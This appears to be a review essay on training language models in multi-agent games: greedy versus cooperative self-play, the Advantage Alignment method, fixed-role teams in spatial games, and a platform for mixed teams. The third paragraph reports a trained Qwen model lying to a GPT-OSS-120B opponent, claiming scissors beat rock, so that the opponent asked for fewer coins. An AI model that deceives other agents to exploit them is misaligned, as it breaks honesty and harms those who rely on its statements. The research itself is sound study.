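Each model trained by playing with a current copy of itself, and each player was rewarded only for its own points. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated somewhat at first and gradually stopped. In Trust-and-Split, the players still told each other truthfully which hand they held, but they no longer used communication to cooperate, and both asked for all the coins.

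Greedy training doesn't necessarily lower an agent's own score with strangers. The researchers also trained cooperative agents by rewarding each player for the pair's total points. A greedy agent paired with one of these averaged 50.6 points per round, while its partner averaged 17.5. The greedy agent did very well for itself with this unfamiliar partner, but the pair earned about a third less than two cooperative agents would have.

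The same behaviour could also work against a more experienced model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model's score rose while its opponent's fell. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. GPT-5 nano could also be exploited, though the researchers could afford only one training run against it.

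### Advantage Alignment

The paper's remedy adapts Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small networks, to language models. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage A_t, which is how much better the agent did from round t onwards than in other games with the same starting conditions. Advantage Alignment uses

A_t + βγ × B_t × (the sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A_k),

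where B_t is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ gives less weight to rounds further back. If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive, and the method reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and the same actions lose credit. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and to punish bad treatment, much as tit-for-tat does.

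Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent gets only the information an ordinary player would. During training, the agent played with its current copy half the time and with an earlier saved version otherwise, as in ranked policy memory. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First player | Second player | First player's return | Second player's return |
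|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents scored only slightly less than two greedy agents do against each other. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, so they weren't simply generous. In the prisoner's dilemma they averaged 2.96 out of 3 with their own copies and lost only about the first round to a program that always defected. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible from it, the opponent learned to cooperate. This test is demanding because the opponent could search for weaknesses that no training partner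 had found.

When the researchers removed the new term by setting β to zero, every run became greedy, even though the agents still practised with earlier versions. That practice did matter in the game with hats, books and balls, where agents trained without it fell back to roughly the greedy score.

The held-out partners were fixed programs, greedy and cooperative agents, and a learning opponent. All the trained partners started from the same Qwen model. The study paired agents by seed, so each Advantage Alignment agent played its own copy but never an agent from another run. Pairings between runs matter because two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If agents from different runs were paired at random, both would be cooperative in only 15 of the 28 possible pairings, or 54%. Even two cooperative agents might disagree about what counts as unfair treatment and punish each other for it.

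The method may also be hard to transfer to other models. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3 7B broke down after about 400 training steps and began to produce malformed text.

### Teams of small models with fixed roles

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) extended this kind of training to games with a map: seven-player Clean Up and Commons Harvest, and two Overcooked kitchens. Every player received the team's total reward, so no one could gain by free-riding at the others' expense.

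Small models could not play at all with basic moves. In one game, a model facing west fired its cleaning beam into the sand although the dirt was to the north. It chose the beam in 95.8% of its decisions, and training on these basic moves only raised the share to 98.4%. Reinforcement learning can't reward a successful plan that the model never tries. Mao and Perrault therefore gave the models a menu of larger actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the menu from each game's source code. A program then played at random and hid each option in situations where it had failed repeatedly and never succeeded. Path-finding code carried out the action the model chose.

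Each player also had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared, frozen model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B from one training run of each kind.

| Set-up | Clean Up, apples | Overcooked, soups | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, basic moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Trained, basic moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
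| Trained, menu, private adapters | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

Private adapters made the largest difference in Clean Up, where the team needs some players to clean and others to eat. Players sharing one adapter all tended to do the same thing, whereas with private adapters three became cleaners, three became eaters and one hardly moved. In Commons Harvest, the number of apples rose only moderately, but about 2.5 of the six patches survived to the end. The untrained team had destroyed all six by about halfway.

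The Overcooked results show why a team score can be misleading. In Asymmetric Advantages, the two cooks mostly worked separately. One did most of the work, the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never passed each other anything. Playing alone, the cooks delivered four and two soups, and the team delivered more than either, so Mao and Perrault go slightly too far in concluding that one agent ran the whole kitchen while its partner idled. In Forced Coordination, which requires both cooks, trained teams still delivered 7.6 soups on average.

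Mao and Perrault tested the agents only alone or with the teammates they had trained with. Because each agent has its own adapter, there is good reason to expect them to coordinate poorly with strangers. A cleaner has learned to work with three teammates who reliably pick apples. If it were instead joined by three cleaners from another run, the river might be clean but few players would pick apples. Training on a shared reward can also leave agents open to exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, it produced the cooperative agents that greedy strangers exploited.

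### A platform for mixed teams

Comparing trained and untrained models with the same strangers is awkward partly because reinforcement learners take numbers as input, language models take text, and people need a screen and controls. *MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform that handles these differences. Each player runs as a separate process and exchanges standard messages with the game, so a trained policy, a language model and a person can play on one team. Researchers can use the same random seeds for each line-up. In one example, a two-against-two football game, GPT-4o and a trained policy play against a copy of that policy and a player that acts at random.

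Zhang and colleagues had already paired ProAgent with several kinds of trained learner in Overcooked, so *MOSAIC* goes too far in arguing that existing software made fair comparisons of this kind impossible. Researchers have, however, had to build each such comparison separately. *MOSAIC* reports measurements of its own software, such as how quickly it can display a game, but not how well the mixed teams play. Its football example would also be a weak test of teamwork, because beating a team with a random player doesn't require much coordination. A better test would put a pretrained language model, the same model after self-play, and a separately trained policy in turn in the same place on a team, with the same unfamiliar teammates each time.
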